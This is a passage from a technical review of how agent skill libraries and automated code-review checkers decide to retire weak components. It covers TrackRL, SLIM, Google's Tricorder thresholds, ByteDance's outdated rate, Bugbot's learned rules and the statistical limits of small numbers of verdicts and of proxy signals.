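The experiment then compared two rules. The gain rule retires a skill if the model's scores with and without it differ by less than 0.1. The level rule retires a skill if the model scores at least 0.8 without it. The gain rule removed 42 of the 73 uncovered skills. The level rule removed none, and could not have removed any, because a skill counts as uncovered only if the model scores below 0.4 without it.

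A fairer test used 124 skills that had two tasks each. One task supplied the scores for the decision, and the other determined the skill's state. In 29 decisions about uncovered skills, the gain rule wrongly retired the skill 13 times (45%) and the level rule 4 times (14%). With so few decisions, the 95% interval for the difference is wide, from 7 to 52 percentage points.

A combined rule retires a skill only if the gain is small and the score with the skill is at least 0.7. It did at least as well, removing 7% of the uncovered skills in the same test. The evidence therefore supports checking the level of performance, but not ignoring the gain. The level rule retired 49 internalized skills that the combined rule kept, and 39 of those still raised the model's score by at least 0.1. It makes sense to keep those 39 if keeping a skill takes few resources.

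### Why more tasks help more than more runs

A retirement decision should not depend on which task the tester chose. The researchers used Cohen's kappa to measure how well each rule's decisions agreed across a skill's two tasks. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The level rule scored 0.42 and the gain rule 0.23. Neither figure is high, and the interval for the difference, 0.01 to 0.38, only just excludes zero.

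Most of the disagreement comes from the task. According to *Beyond Gain*, the variance of the error in a skill's unaided score is about

0.053/(number of tasks) + 0.036/(number of tasks × runs per task)

One task run three times gives 0.065. Running it nine times lowers this only to 0.057, but running three different tasks once each lowers it to 0.030. This is another reason to spread human verdicts over different code changes.

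The automatic marking also contained errors. Claude Opus 5.5 regraded 99 marks from runs near the retirement threshold and found no support for 9% of the full marks. Such errors raised scores near the threshold by about 0.1, enough to make some skills look internalized when they were not.

The right decision also depends on the model. The level rule gave contradictory decisions for 37% of skills across the four models. Under each rule, between 19% and 32% of the skills retired for one model still worked for another. Operators who retire a skill for one model should therefore repeat the comparison after a model update.

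### What happened after the deletions

The researchers also carried out the retirements on SkillsBench, a public set of tasks that come with their own skills. They had usable tests for 59 skills. Here they used a stricter form of the gain rule, which counts a run as a success only if it meets every requirement.

This rule retired 31 skills. For 28 of them, no run had fully passed with or without the skill, so both success rates were zero. Yet on these tests the model met an average of 56% of the skill-related requirements without the skill and more with it, a benefit hidden by scoring each run as all or nothing.

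Suppose 5% of runs pass in full without a skill and 20% pass with it. With three runs of each kind, the chance that none of the six passes is (0.95 × 0.80)³, or 44%. A skill that quadruples the success rate would therefore have a 44% chance of being retired as useless. Reviewers would create the same problem if they marked a whole code review as wrong because of one wrong comment.

Deleting the skills had little measurable effect. The average score rose by 0.2 points after the researchers deleted the 18 skills chosen by the level rule, and fell by 0.6 points after they deleted the 31 chosen by the gain rule, both well within the margin of error. Deleting every skill lowered the score by 19 points, so the benchmark could detect a large loss. But the level rule's deletions affected only 17 of the 81 tasks, and the loss on those could have been as large as 11 points. *Beyond Gain* provides good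 evidence that gain rules often misjudge skills, but no evidence that these mistakes make an agent perform worse.

### TrackRL: withholding skills at random

TrackRL, the method in *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, manages skills while a model learns by trial and error. The model changes throughout training, so a skill can become unnecessary within a few dozen training steps.

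The search step selects a few skills for each task, and the model attempts the task eight times. In most attempts, TrackRL flips a fair coin for each selected skill to decide whether to include it. A skill doesn't look bad just because its tasks are hard, since all eight attempts use the same task and model. The coin flips are also independent, so a useless skill won't keep being credited for the success of a good one selected alongside it.

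The same attempts also test every selected skill at once. The operators in the running example could use this design by switching each of the 12 checkers off at random on some code changes, provided they can score the agent's work as a whole. Switching each checker off on 10% of code changes instead of half would inconvenience users less, but would require about 2.8 times as many code changes for the same precision.

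A skill's utility is its weighted average gain over many such comparisons. A comparison of n₁ attempts with the skill and n₂ without it has weight n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂), so for a given total number of attempts, an even split counts most. Here is an invented example.

| Comparison | Successes with the skill | Successes without it | Difference | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | +50 points | 2.0 |
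| 2 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 points | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 2 | −17 points | 1.5 |

The weighted average is +14 points. Its standard error depends on how far the differences d lie from the utility u:

√( Σ w(d − u)² / (W × (G − 1)) )

Here w is the weight of a comparison, W the sum of the weights and G the number of comparisons. The result is 20 points, so three comparisons cannot show whether this skill helps or harms. TrackRL also reduces the weight of old comparisons by 2% at each training step, so their weight halves after about 34 steps.

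TrackRL's other measure, mastery, is the model's success rate on attempts where the search step selected a skill but the coin flip withheld it. TrackRL estimates it with the beta-binomial model and the prior Beta(1, 1). If 18 of 20 such attempts succeed, the posterior is Beta(19, 3), with a mean of 86% and a standard error of 7 points.

After each training step, TrackRL applies these rules:

- A new skill has a protected trial period. It stays in the library until it has at least ten comparisons, however bad its results.
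- A skill is harmful if its utility plus two standard errors is below zero. TrackRL removes it permanently and rejects new skills that closely resemble it.
- A skill is redundant if its utility is zero or less and its mastery minus two standard errors is high enough. It must be at least 50%, and at least the model's usual success rate on that type of task without skills.
- If the library holds more than 300 skills of one kind, TrackRL drops those that have finished their trial and have a utility of zero or less, starting with the lowest.

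In the example, mastery minus two standard errors is 72%. The skill could be redundant if the model usually succeeds on 65% of such tasks without skills, but not if it usually succeeds on 80%. This comparison keeps a skill from looking unnecessary just because its tasks are easy. TrackRL applies the redundancy test only to skills that guide a whole task, because a run may succeed without advice on a single step for many other reasons.

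An uncovered skill passes the tests for harm and redundancy because it does no harm and the model has not mastered the task. TrackRL removes such a skill only when the library is full. Most removals happened this way, and few skills met the stricter conditions for harm or redundancy. TrackRL also repeats the harm test at every step without correcting for repeated testing, so the risk of permanently banning a harmless skill is higher than the threshold of two standard errors suggests.

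### TrackRL's results and ablations

The main test was ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating an object and putting it away. The trained model completed 78.1% of 128 games with its skills and 72.7% without them. A model trained without a skill library completed 58.6%. SkillRL, a method that never removes skills, reached 62.1% with its skills. On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, TrackRL solved 23.2% of the ordinary test tasks with its skills, while a model trained without a library solved 15.5%.

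TrackRL's lead was much smaller when training began from a stronger model. It completed 98.4% of the ALFWorld games with its skills, compared with 96.9% for the best competing method, a difference of two games.

An ablation switches off one part of a method to measure what that part contributes. When TrackRL included or withheld all the selected skills together, success with skills fell from 78.1% to 61.7%. Grouping them made it impossible to tell which skill had helped. When TrackRL measured each skill but never removed any, success with skills fell to 71.9%, a drop that could be chance on 128 games. Success without skills fell from 72.7% to 53.1%, which is too large to dismiss as chance. Removing skills seems to have made the model learn to work without them, a benefit that an operator who doesn't train the model would not get.

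One skill that stayed in the library had a utility of 7 points after 310 comparisons. Each comparison included up to eight attempts, so that estimate may be based on nearly 2,500 runs. An operator who relies on human verdicts could therefore detect a large benefit or harm from a component, but rarely a 7-point effect.

### When SLIM, SkillForge and SELM retire a skill

*Dynamic Skill Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced SLIM, which also measures the gain during training. Every ten training steps, SLIM takes a few frequently used skills and reruns the tasks that rely on them with one skill removed. It retires a skill if the smoothed gain stays low. *SkillForge* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler measure, the success rate of runs with the skill. SELM leaves the model unchanged and edits only the library. It keeps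 a moving average of the scores on tasks that used a skill and a confidence count that another model raises or lowers.

| Method | Retires a skill when | Evidence demanded | Can the skill return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrackRL | It does harm, or the model succeeds without it | Ten comparisons | Yes if redundant, no if harmful |
| SLIM | Its smoothed gain stays below a limit | A minimum number of uses and a run of low results | SLIM has no step for restoring it |
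| SkillForge | Fewer than 40% of runs with it succeed | 20 uses, or 50 for an original skill | No |
| SELM | Its average score is below 0.05, or its confidence is zero or less | No minimum | Not under the same name |

SLIM uses only the gain to decide whether to retire a skill, so it can't distinguish internalized skills from uncovered ones. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a retired skill may be internalized, redundant, noisy or obsolete. SLIM partly compensates by writing a new skill when the agent keeps failing tasks that an existing skill should cover.

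SkillForge's measure ignores how hard the tasks are. Ge and colleagues checked it against each skill's marginal contribution, and the two methods agreed on 93% of retirement decisions. Most disagreements involved rarely used skills with success rates close to the 40% limit. A longer trial reduces such errors. If half of the runs with a skill succeed in the long run, its observed success rate has a 13% chance of being below 40% after 20 uses, but only a 6% chance after 50.

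The SkillForge study also includes human judgement, but of the retired skills rather than the agent's output. Two annotators classified 318 retirements by cause, attributing 74.5% to an overly rigid order of steps and only 3.1% to the model no longer needing the skill. Their initial agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.5. The 3.1% is a poor measure of how common unnecessary skills are, because runs with such skills usually succeed and SkillForge would seldom retire them.

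Before they declined, 57% of the retired skills had earned "stable" status, which requires at least 30 uses and a 70% success rate, so here too past success did not reliably predict later performance.

SELM can act on much less evidence. One of its typical spreadsheet skills had an average score of 0.44. Each new batch of tasks makes up 40% of that average, so five consecutive batches without a success would bring it below 0.05. A single downvote can be enough to retire a skill with a confidence of 1. Retiring skills this quickly is less risky when the model and tasks stay fixed and a skill is easy to rewrite, but neither condition is certain for a deployed checker.

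### Switching retirement off

SLIM's success rate on ALFWorld fell from 87.5% to 73.4% when its retirement step was switched off, so that it could add skills but not delete them. This was slightly below the 75.0% of SkillRL, which also keeps every skill.

Shen and colleagues also tested other ways of limiting the library. Holding it at 38 skills by deleting the least recently used gave 75.6%, so a smaller library was not enough by itself. Choosing at random which skills to keep, delete or add gave 68.8%, lower than never retiring a skill. Frequency of use was also a poor guide to a skill's value. One rarely used skill for cleaning tasks added 25 points on the tasks where it applied.

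Removing every skill also hurt performance. Skill0, a rival method, phases out all skills during training, and its success rate fell from 92.2% to 76.6% when it removed the last ones. SLIM started with 38 skills and ended with 21.

The benefit was much smaller in SkillForge. Switching off retirement lowered success by 1.0 point on ALFWorld, 2.5 points on a simulated shopping site and 0.8 points on question answering. Ge and colleagues trained each version only once, so differences this small may not be repeatable. Removing the trial and stable stages, so that a skill was either active or retired, lowered average success by 1.7 points. These ablations support retiring skills based on evidence, but they don't show how much an operator would gain.

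### Letting retired skills return

A retired skill can do harm again if the process that wrote it writes it a second time. To prevent this, SELM keeps a list of retired names, called a graveyard, and blocks new skills with those names. Without the list, accuracy on spreadsheet tasks fell from 56.5% to 50.4%. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the same advice can easily get past the block if the process gives it another name.

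A permanent block keeps out a useful skill if the retirement was a mistake or the model later loses an ability. TrackRL therefore blocks only harmful skills. If the model starts failing at tasks that a redundant skill used to help with, TrackRL can generate the skill again and admit it as new, with no record and a new trial period.

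## Records of deployed systems: how companies remove weak checkers

Companies were removing weak checkers years before agents had skill libraries. Most of the public records come from code review, where a checker comments on a proposed change and developers accept, dispute or ignore the comment. Operators usually decide whether to remove a checker by comparing its rate of bad reactions with a fixed percentage. None of the records below reports using a sequential test or a control chart for this decision, but the earlier calculations can show how well a fixed percentage works with few verdicts.

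### Google's probation rule

Tricorder is Google's platform for static analysis, which examines source code for faults without running it. When Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues described it in *Tricorder* (2015), it ran about 30 checkers, called analyzers, many of them from other teams in the company.

Developers reacted to findings by clicking. "Not useful" registered an objection, "Please fix" let a reviewer ask the author of the code to act, and "Apply fix" accepted a suggested correction. From these clicks Google calculated

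not-useful rate = Not useful / (Not useful + Please fix + Apply fix)

At a rate of 10% or more, the analyzer went on probation and its writer had to show progress. Above 25%, the Tricorder team could switch it off immediately, but the team usually worked with the writer to fix it. A temporary rise worried the team less if the analyzer affected few developers. The running example uses the same two percentages, except that its operators still accept a rate of exactly 10%.

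On an average day, Tricorder produced about 93,000 findings. Reviewers clicked "Please fix" on 716 of them, and 48 received a "Not useful" click, so fewer than 1% received either click. Most of the others never appeared in the review because they were about lines the developer had not changed. In late 2014, the not-useful rate across all analyzers was typically about 5%, and below 4% excluding analyzers on probation.

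One analyzer, DocComments, looked for errors in the documentation of Java code. It began 2014 on probation, and its developer worked to bring the rate below 10%. In week 24 a bug entered the analyzer, and "Not useful" clicks rose sharply. The developer traced the cause through bug reports and click logs and released a fix in week 33.

A shortage of verdicts probably explains little of that nine-week gap. During the year, 3,694 people clicked "Please fix" on a DocComments finding at least once and 954 clicked "Not useful", an average of at least 89 clicks a week. The CUSUM described earlier needs about 33 verdicts to catch a rise from 10% to 25%, which would take less than three days to collect at that rate. Most of the nine weeks must have been spent noticing the problem, diagnosing it and releasing the repair. For a checker with five verdicts a week, collecting enough verdicts would add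 another six or seven weeks.

Developers who clicked "Not useful" were offered a bug report form to explain their objection, which helped with diagnosis. Between 10% and 60% of clicks led to a report, depending on the analyzer. For one analyzer, 75% of the reports came from people who had misunderstood the message, so the rate of "Not useful" clicks alone would have counted against it even though it was finding real problems. Its writers fixed this by rewording the message and linking to more documentation.

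### What became of the 10% line

By 2018 Tricorder had 146 analyzers and a stricter rule for disabling them. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) reports that the team disabled any analyzer above 10% until its authors improved it. The team rarely removed an analyzer permanently. Several times it switched one off while the analyzer's author removed or revised its noisiest checks. The paper's lead author had picked the 10% figure "somewhat arbitrarily", but the team found that it suited developers and matched the cut-offs of similar systems elsewhere.

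A chapter in Google's 2020 book *Software Engineering at Google* confirms that the team still disabled analyzers whose writers did not lower the not-useful rate, but it gives no percentage. Public sources therefore document the practice up to 2020, but the 10% threshold only up to 2018.

*AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (Vijayvergiya, Salawa and colleagues, 2024) describes AutoCommenter, a later Google checker that uses a language model to find violations of coding guidelines and links each comment to the relevant guideline. Its developers wanted at least 80% of reactions to be positive before a wide release. That allowed up to 20% negative reactions, twice the share that put a Tricorder analyzer on probation.

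During early use, the share of positive reactions stalled at 54%. The team asked 15 developers to judge about 370 comments that users had already reacted to, without showing them the reactions. The developers rated 60% of the comments useful and described recurring problems with the rest. Some comments linked to a page that covered several guidelines, so the reader could not tell which one applied. Others were correct but trivial, such as a request to add a full stop at the end of a code comment.

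The team suppressed comments about 17 guidelines. When it recalculated the share of useful comments without them, the share rose from 60% to 74% based on the raters' verdicts and from 54% to 66% based on the users' reactions. The team then suppressed five more guidelines and rewrote the summaries of frequently cited ones, which was enough to reach 80%.

The recalculated figures probably overstate the benefit of suppressing those 17 guidelines, because the same comments were used to choose the guidelines. The evidence on each guideline may also have been thin. About 222 of the 370 comments were useful, and raising that share to 74% requires removing at least 70 comments that weren't, or about four per guideline. Four bad ratings can be due to chance, but the raters also explained what was wrong. If the errors share a plausible cause, such as a page with too many topics, that is evidence in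 addition to the number of errors.

The AutoCommenter team also had to suppress outdated guidance. Within days of AutoCommenter's release to about 3,000 volunteers, users filed many complaints about one guideline on Python imports. The guideline had changed in early 2022, but the model had learned from older reviews. Retraining would have taken too long, so the team wrote a filter to suppress the affected comments. The team did not need to estimate an error rate once it knew that the guideline had changed.

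### How many clicks are enough?

A fixed percentage doesn't specify how much evidence it should be based on. Ljungberg, Åkerman and colleagues ran into this problem when they built a similar system, MEAN, at a company with more than 3,000 employees (*Case Study on Data-driven Deployment of Program Analysis*, 2021). By Google's formula, an analyzer whose only click is "Not useful" has a rate of 100%, and they found no guidance on how many clicks make the rate reliable.

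The maintainers therefore set their own minimum. They disabled a category of findings if users marked more than 5% of its published comments as not useful, and considered that percentage reliable once the category had 100 comments. They disabled a smaller category only if it had at least five "Not useful" clicks. Over eight weeks they disabled 20 categories, 16 of them because of such clicks.

One person can click many times, so a minimum number of clicks may not represent several independent opinions. Only 52 of the 407 people connected to the analyzed changes ever clicked "Not useful", and two of them made 280 of the 571 clicks. One developer could therefore have switched off a small category alone. A safer rule would count how many different people clicked and on how many different code changes.

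### Google's lines applied to 20 verdicts

Suppose the operators of the 12 checkers apply Google's rule to each checker's verdicts from the past four weeks. Two wrong verdicts in 20 are exactly 10%, which is enough for probation under the 2015 rule. The 2018 wording requires a rate above 10%, so probation would take three wrong verdicts in 20.

| True error rate | Chance of reaching 10% | Chance of exceeding 10% | Chance of exceeding 25% |
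|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12% | 2% | under 0.01% |
| 5% | 26% | 8% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 61% | 32% | 1.1% |
| 25% | 98% | 91% | 38% |

A healthy checker with a 10% error rate would go on probation 61% of the time, and one with a 5% error rate would do so 26% of the time. If the operators repeat the check every four weeks with new verdicts, the checker with the 5% error rate has a 98% chance of going on probation at least once in a year.

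False probations can also mislead operators about whether their repairs worked. After an unlucky month, the 5% checker has a 74% chance of falling below the probation line the next month, even if nobody changes it. If someone rewrote its prompt in the meantime, operators would probably credit the new prompt for the improvement.

More verdicts solve the problem for checkers well below the 10% threshold. With 200 verdicts, the checker with a true rate of 5% has an observed rate of 10% or more only 0.3% of the time. But a checker with a true rate of exactly 10% still reaches the threshold about half the time, however many verdicts reviewers collect. The sequential test therefore uses two separate error rates.

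Google's two thresholds also leave a gap between keeping a checker and shutting it down, and checkers in that gap are on probation. The table compares these thresholds with the SPRT limits from the running example.

| Verdicts | Google: shut down at | SPRT: condemn at | Google: keep with at most | SPRT: clear with at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 wrong | 4 wrong | 0 wrong | not yet possible |
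| 10 | 3 wrong | 5 wrong | 0 wrong | not yet possible |
| 20 | 6 wrong | 6 wrong | 1 wrong | 1 wrong |
| 30 | 8 wrong | 8 wrong | 2 wrong | 2 wrong |
| 100 | 26 wrong | 20 wrong | 9 wrong | 14 wrong |

At 20 and 30 verdicts, the two rules happen to agree exactly. With fewer verdicts, the fixed lines permit a shutdown too early. With five, for example, operators would be allowed to shut down a checker after two errors, which a healthy checker makes in 8% of weeks. With 100 verdicts, the fixed lines permit a shutdown too late, because 20 errors are already strong evidence of a 25% error rate.

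Operators who prefer simple percentages can therefore get a reasonable rule by waiting for 20 verdicts and deciding once. They would rarely shut down a healthy checker. A checker with a 25% error rate would have a 38% chance of shutdown and a 59% chance of probation. Recalculating the percentage after every new verdict would bring back the problem of repeated testing, which the fixed percentage cutoffs do not control.

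### ByteDance's two measures

The operators of BitsAI-CR judge each of its rules by two measures. The first is precision, which Sun and colleagues compile weekly from the daily labelled sample. The second is the outdated rate, which needs no labelling. Of the comments that developers saw during a week, it is the share whose flagged lines somebody later changed:

outdated rate = seen comments with a later change to a flagged line / all seen comments

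The second measure is included because a rule can be correct and still produce comments that developers don't want, which precision counts as successes. For example, BitsAI-CR once flagged an unexplained number, 100, in a piece of code. The comment followed the standards of the programming language Go, but the developer disliked it.

Sun and colleagues assess rules over 14 days against an outdated rate of about 25% and a precision of about 65%, each give or take five percentage points. They don't say whether a rule must fail on one measure or both. If a rule has low precision, they collect its errors to retrain the model. If its precision is high but developers consistently leave the flagged code alone, they consider removing the rule.

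A precision of 65% means an error rate of 35%, which would count as bad in the running example. Measuring a rule's precision to within five points at 95% confidence takes about 350 verdicts in the 14 days. With 20 verdicts, the margin of error is about 21 points. Sun and colleagues set no minimum number of verdicts per rule. Some types of issue accounted for only 0.01% of comments, so the criterion can't have worked equally well for all of them.

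The published record of removals covers 18 weeks and only the rules for Go. For the first ten weeks, the outdated rate stayed around 15%, although precision was improving. The outdated rate reached about 20% after the team expanded the set to 73 rules. In week 14, the team began removing rules that did badly on the two measures, and the rate peaked at 26.7% in week 18. The outdated rate for comments by human reviewers at ByteDance varied between 35% and 46%.

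### Why the rise does not prove that removal worked

The outdated rate rose after the removals began, but other things could have raised it. The team evaluated the system every week and made targeted adjustments, including retraining. Over the 18 weeks, the precision of the comments that reached users rose from about 25% to a peak of 75%. The outdated rate had also risen five points before the first removal, while the team was adding rules.

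Chance may also have contributed. A rule that looks bad for 14 days has often been unlucky during that time, so the average would have partly recovered even if the rule had stayed. The 26.7% figure also comes from the highest week in the series, and a peak week tends to overstate the underlying rate.

Even if the removals caused the rise, it would not necessarily mean that reviews improved, because removing a rule with a below-average outdated rate automatically raises the average. Sun and colleagues published the outdated rate for each type of issue, and the weighted average is about 23.5%. Comments on unexplained numbers and text strings made up about a fifth of the total and had a rate of 18.9%. Deleting them all would raise the average to 24.7% without developers making any more changes. The number of comments followed by a change would fall by about a sixth, and the outdated rate would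 not reflect the problems that went unreported because their rules had been removed.

ByteDance could separate these explanations by switching a rule off in a random half of its repositories. Retraining, chance variation between weeks and changes in developers' habits would then affect both halves alike. The team could compare the number of problems fixed in each half as well as the average rate.

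### Bugbot's learned rules

Bugbot, the code reviewer of the software company Cursor, automates the whole life of a rule. Zhao, in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* (April 2026), names three signals from which Bugbot writes candidate rules:

- reactions to its comments, such as a downvote
- replies in which developers explain what was wrong
- comments by human reviewers on problems that Bugbot missed

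Bugbot keeps evaluating each candidate rule against new code changes. As signal accumulates, the candidate can become active and start to influence reviews. If an active rule draws "consistent negative signal", Bugbot can disable it. Users can also edit or delete rules. Cursor's release notes, *Bugbot Learned Rules and MCP Support*, describe the same process and add only that Bugbot promotes and disables rules automatically.

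Cursor reports that users had turned on learning in more than 110,000 repositories and that Bugbot had generated more than 44,000 rules, fewer than one for every two repositories. Before merging their code, developers resolved 78% of the bugs Bugbot reported, up from 52% in July 2025. A language model judged whether each bug was resolved, in a sample of 50,310 code changes from public repositories. Zhao credits the improvement up to that point entirely to offline experiments, so that improvement is not evidence that learned rules help.

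Neither announcement states how many reactions promote or disable a rule, over what period Bugbot counts them, or how many rules it has disabled. The number of downvotes needed to disable a rule greatly affects how long it lasts. If "consistent" meant two downvotes in a row, and every finding received an independent verdict, a rule with a 10% error rate would last 110 verdicts on average before Bugbot disabled it by mistake. If it meant three in a row, the rule would last 1,110. A rule with a 25% error rate would last 20 verdicts in the first case and 84 in the second.

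### An error rate that rose after launch

The last record comes from customer support and has far more expert verdicts than the others. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions about a company's referral program. Before launch, it ran for eight days in a randomized trial against the older, scripted bot. Experts found at least one error in 9.3% of the agent's conversations and 25.9% of the old bot's.

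The company also required that critical errors affect no more than 5% of reviewed cases. Five trained assessors judged each case, and an error category counted only if at least three of them chose it. Critical errors appeared in 0.7% of 722 cases, with a 95% interval of 0.3% to 1.6%, which is entirely below the limit. Ruling out a 5% rate with 95% confidence requires at least 59 reviewed cases with no critical errors, which takes 12 weeks at five cases a week.

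The experts continued to review conversations after launch. On 19 of the first 25 days, they recorded errors of any severity in 1,644 of 13,615 consultations (12.1%), up from 9.3%. Stoianov and colleagues describe this comparison as descriptive and do not call the rise a degradation, because the mix of conversations and how they were selected for review may have differed between the two periods. During the trial, by contrast, the assessors judged random samples from both systems over the same days, without knowing which system had produced each conversation.

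The trial sample was also small, which is another reason for caution. The experts reviewed 747 conversations across both systems. If about half came from the agent, the 95% interval for the rise runs from slightly below zero to almost six percentage points. The later sample is much larger, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty in the trial rate. An operator who ignored that uncertainty and treated 9.3% as an exact baseline would conclude that the rate had clearly risen, because the later rate would be 11 standard errors above it.

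Other measures from the same weeks are also ambiguous. The average satisfaction score fell from 4.38 in the trial to between 4.08 and 4.10 after launch, which could reflect a real decline. But the share of conversations the agent closed without human help rose from 81% to between 84% and 88%, so it may have been completing harder cases that it had previously passed to a person.

The company could narrow down the explanations with data it already has. Its experts reviewed about 700 consultations on each of the 19 days, enough to plot the daily error rate. A steady rise would suggest that something had changed after launch. A rate of 12% from the first day would point to the change in traffic, the selection of cases or a lucky trial. The same assessors could also regrade a random set of trial conversations to check whether the standard for an error had shifted.

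## Clicks, code changes and model judgements as substitutes for expert verdicts

An operator who gets five expert verdicts a week on a checker usually has far more evidence that is easier to collect. Users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, developers change the flagged code or leave it alone, and a language model can judge every finding at little cost. These are proxy signals, measurements used in place of expert verdicts. If a checker reports 50 findings a week, a proxy that covers all of them provides as many data points in one week as the experts do in ten.

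More data reduces random error but not bias. A proxy that rejects one in ten correct findings will keep doing so no matter how many findings it covers. The operator therefore needs to know how often a proxy's verdicts differ from an expert's, and in which direction, before using it in a test or a control chart.

### Silence and activity are both ambiguous

Most findings get no reaction. In *CODEREVIEWBENCH*, Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) studied 518,000 merged GitHub code changes that AI tools had reviewed. After the tool's review, nobody pushed a further commit in 61% of them, and nobody commented in 75%. The developer may have found the review useless or may never have read it. The share of code changes with any reaction ranged from 32% to 61% across tools. The researchers attribute this difference mostly to where teams use each tool, as tools inside automated pipelines get fewer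 reactions. If an operator counts silence as rejection, a checker could therefore appear to get worse just because a team moved it into such a pipeline.

Developers' edits can also be misleading evidence of whether a finding was right. A developer may rewrite a flagged line for an unrelated reason, which makes a wrong finding look right. Or they may fix a problem because a colleague raised it, and the tool that raised the same problem may get no credit. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues suggest this as one reason the tools' measured precision fell from 60% to 55% on code changes with two or more human reviewers.

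### How closely code changes follow expert judgement

CodeReviewBench counts a tool's suggestion as useful if the developer acted on it. A language model lists the suggestions, lists the problems that developers addressed afterward, and matches the two lists. The tool's automated precision is the share of its suggestions that have a match.

To check this measure, experts repeated the matching for 125 suggestions and agreed with the model on 86% of the 111 cases where they reached a definite answer. They also judged 150 comments from 11 tools without seeing how the developers had responded, and found that 61% identified a real issue. Tools that did better with the experts tended to have higher automated precision, with a rank correlation of 0.69 (0 means no relation and 1 means the same order).

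This correlation is encouraging but imprecise. The experts judged 6 to 32 comments per tool, and with only 11 tools a rough 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 0.9. The 61% also depends on how the researchers counted partial ratings. Experts called 24% of the comments fully accurate and 53% partially accurate. The researchers counted 55 of the 80 partial ratings as real issues because the experts' explanations indicated that a later commit had already fixed the problem.

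Automated precision was also lower than expert accuracy for ten of the 11 tools, and averaged 54% when weighted by the number of comments judged. An operator can use a proxy like this to help rank components, but can't compare it with a fixed error rate such as 10%. The study compared whole products, so it is weak evidence that the proxy can rank the rules inside one product.

### Unresolved comments that developers accepted

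Code-hosting platforms let people mark a discussion thread as resolved, so the resolution rate is easy to collect. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) analysed 54,713 review comments that three AI agents made in Python projects. People had resolved 73% of Copilot's comments, 67% of Cursor's and 55% of Codex's.

To find out why comments stayed unresolved, the researchers read 470 discussions in which the author of the code had replied.

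| What the reply showed | Discussions |
|---|---|
| The developer accepted the comment | 114 |
| The code was deliberately written that way | 112 |
| The comment was incorrect | 67 |
| The developer postponed the change | 25 |
| Other reasons, such as a need for further discussion | 152 |

Counting every unresolved comment as wrong would have mislabelled 114 accepted comments, more than the number that were plainly incorrect. However, these counts come only from the 655 unresolved comments, out of 15,652, that authors replied to. The other 96% may have been left unresolved for different reasons.

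The resolution rate also depends on how easy a comment is to act on. Developers acted on 76% of comments with a ready-made code change and 65% of those without one. The gap persisted when Cynthia and colleagues controlled for length, clarity and type of explanation. A checker's resolution rate may therefore rise when it begins to offer ready-made changes, even if it isn't right more often.

### Edits that repair nothing

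Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, distinguishes closing a review thread from repairing the code. In one example, a function should reject every quantity of zero or less but accepts −3. Reformatting the function makes the review comment "outdated" without changing what the code does. A later edit blocks negative numbers but still lets zero through. The next edit fixes the problem by moving the check to a helper function, but a later change to that helper brings the problem back.

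Alenezi built 441 artificial histories of this kind from 12 types of defect and ran tests at every step to check whether the problem remained. A proxy that treated a problem as fixed once the flagged lines had changed was wrong in 460 of the 631 states where the problem remained, or 73%. It also missed the fix in 41 states, because the developer had fixed the problem by adding code around the flagged line.

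The 73% reflects the mix of histories that Alenezi chose to build, so it does not estimate how often this happens on real platforms. Every comment in the study was also correct to begin with. An operator who wants an error rate risks counting a cosmetic edit as evidence that a wrong finding was right. ByteDance's outdated rate has the same weakness because it also relies on changes to flagged lines. If a team reformats its whole code base, every checker will appear to improve that week.

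A test for the specific problem is a better signal. When Alenezi's procedure used three such tests per problem and reran them whenever relevant code changed, the share of problems still present that it wrongly declared fixed fell to 11%. It also caught 80% of the problems that came back, while a policy that stopped checking after the first success caught none.

### Fix rates that fall because developers learn

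A proxy's meaning can change while the component stays the same. In *Long-term Static Analysis Rule Quality Monitoring Using True Negatives*, Luo, Mukherjee and colleagues tracked five rules in CodeGuru Reviewer, Amazon's code checker, for up to 12 months of use inside the company. They identified every developer who had received a recommendation from a rule and examined that developer's later code changes to which the rule applied. In each change, the developer had fixed the problem after a recommendation, left it in place, or written compliant code from the start.

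One rule flags programs that open a stream of files without closing it. Of the 246 developers whose code it flagged, 142 (58%) fixed the problem the first time. Later, 62 of the 246 wrote code to which the rule applied again. Of these, 48 wrote it correctly from the start, 4 fixed it after a recommendation and 10 left the problem in.

The fix rate settled at around 20% for all five rules, so it could not distinguish good rules from bad ones. The share of developers who wrote compliant code after their first recommendation could distinguish them, because it was about half for three of the rules and about 10% for a rule on naming the expected owner of a storage location.

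The fix rate falls because developers who agree with a rule stop triggering it. Suppose a rule flags code by 100 developers, and 60 agree and fix it. If those 60 never make the mistake again, only the 40 who disagree receive further findings, and the fix rate drops from 60% to zero. A control chart on the fix rate would raise an alarm, even though the rule is as accurate as before and has done what its authors wanted. Clicks and comments have the same problem, since satisfied developers no longer see findings to praise.

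Luo and colleagues did not intend their results to be statistically significant, because few developers encountered the same rule repeatedly. They also had no comparison group. Developers entered the study by making a mistake, so some would have done better the next time without any recommendation. Low compliance does not prove that a rule is bad, since developers sometimes can't know who owns a storage location. Recording when code passes a rule that applies to it helps distinguish rules that developers have learned from rules that they ignore.

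### Correcting for a reviewer's mistakes

Expert reviewers and language models both make mistakes, and these shift the measured error rate. Let m be the probability that a reviewer misses an error by passing a wrong finding, and f the probability that the reviewer falsely rejects a right one. If a share e of a checker's findings is wrong, the reviewer rejects 1 − m of that share, plus f of the remaining 1 − e. The observed error rate is therefore

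o = e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f = f + e(1 − m − f)

Solving for e gives the correction:

e = (o − f)/(1 − m − f)

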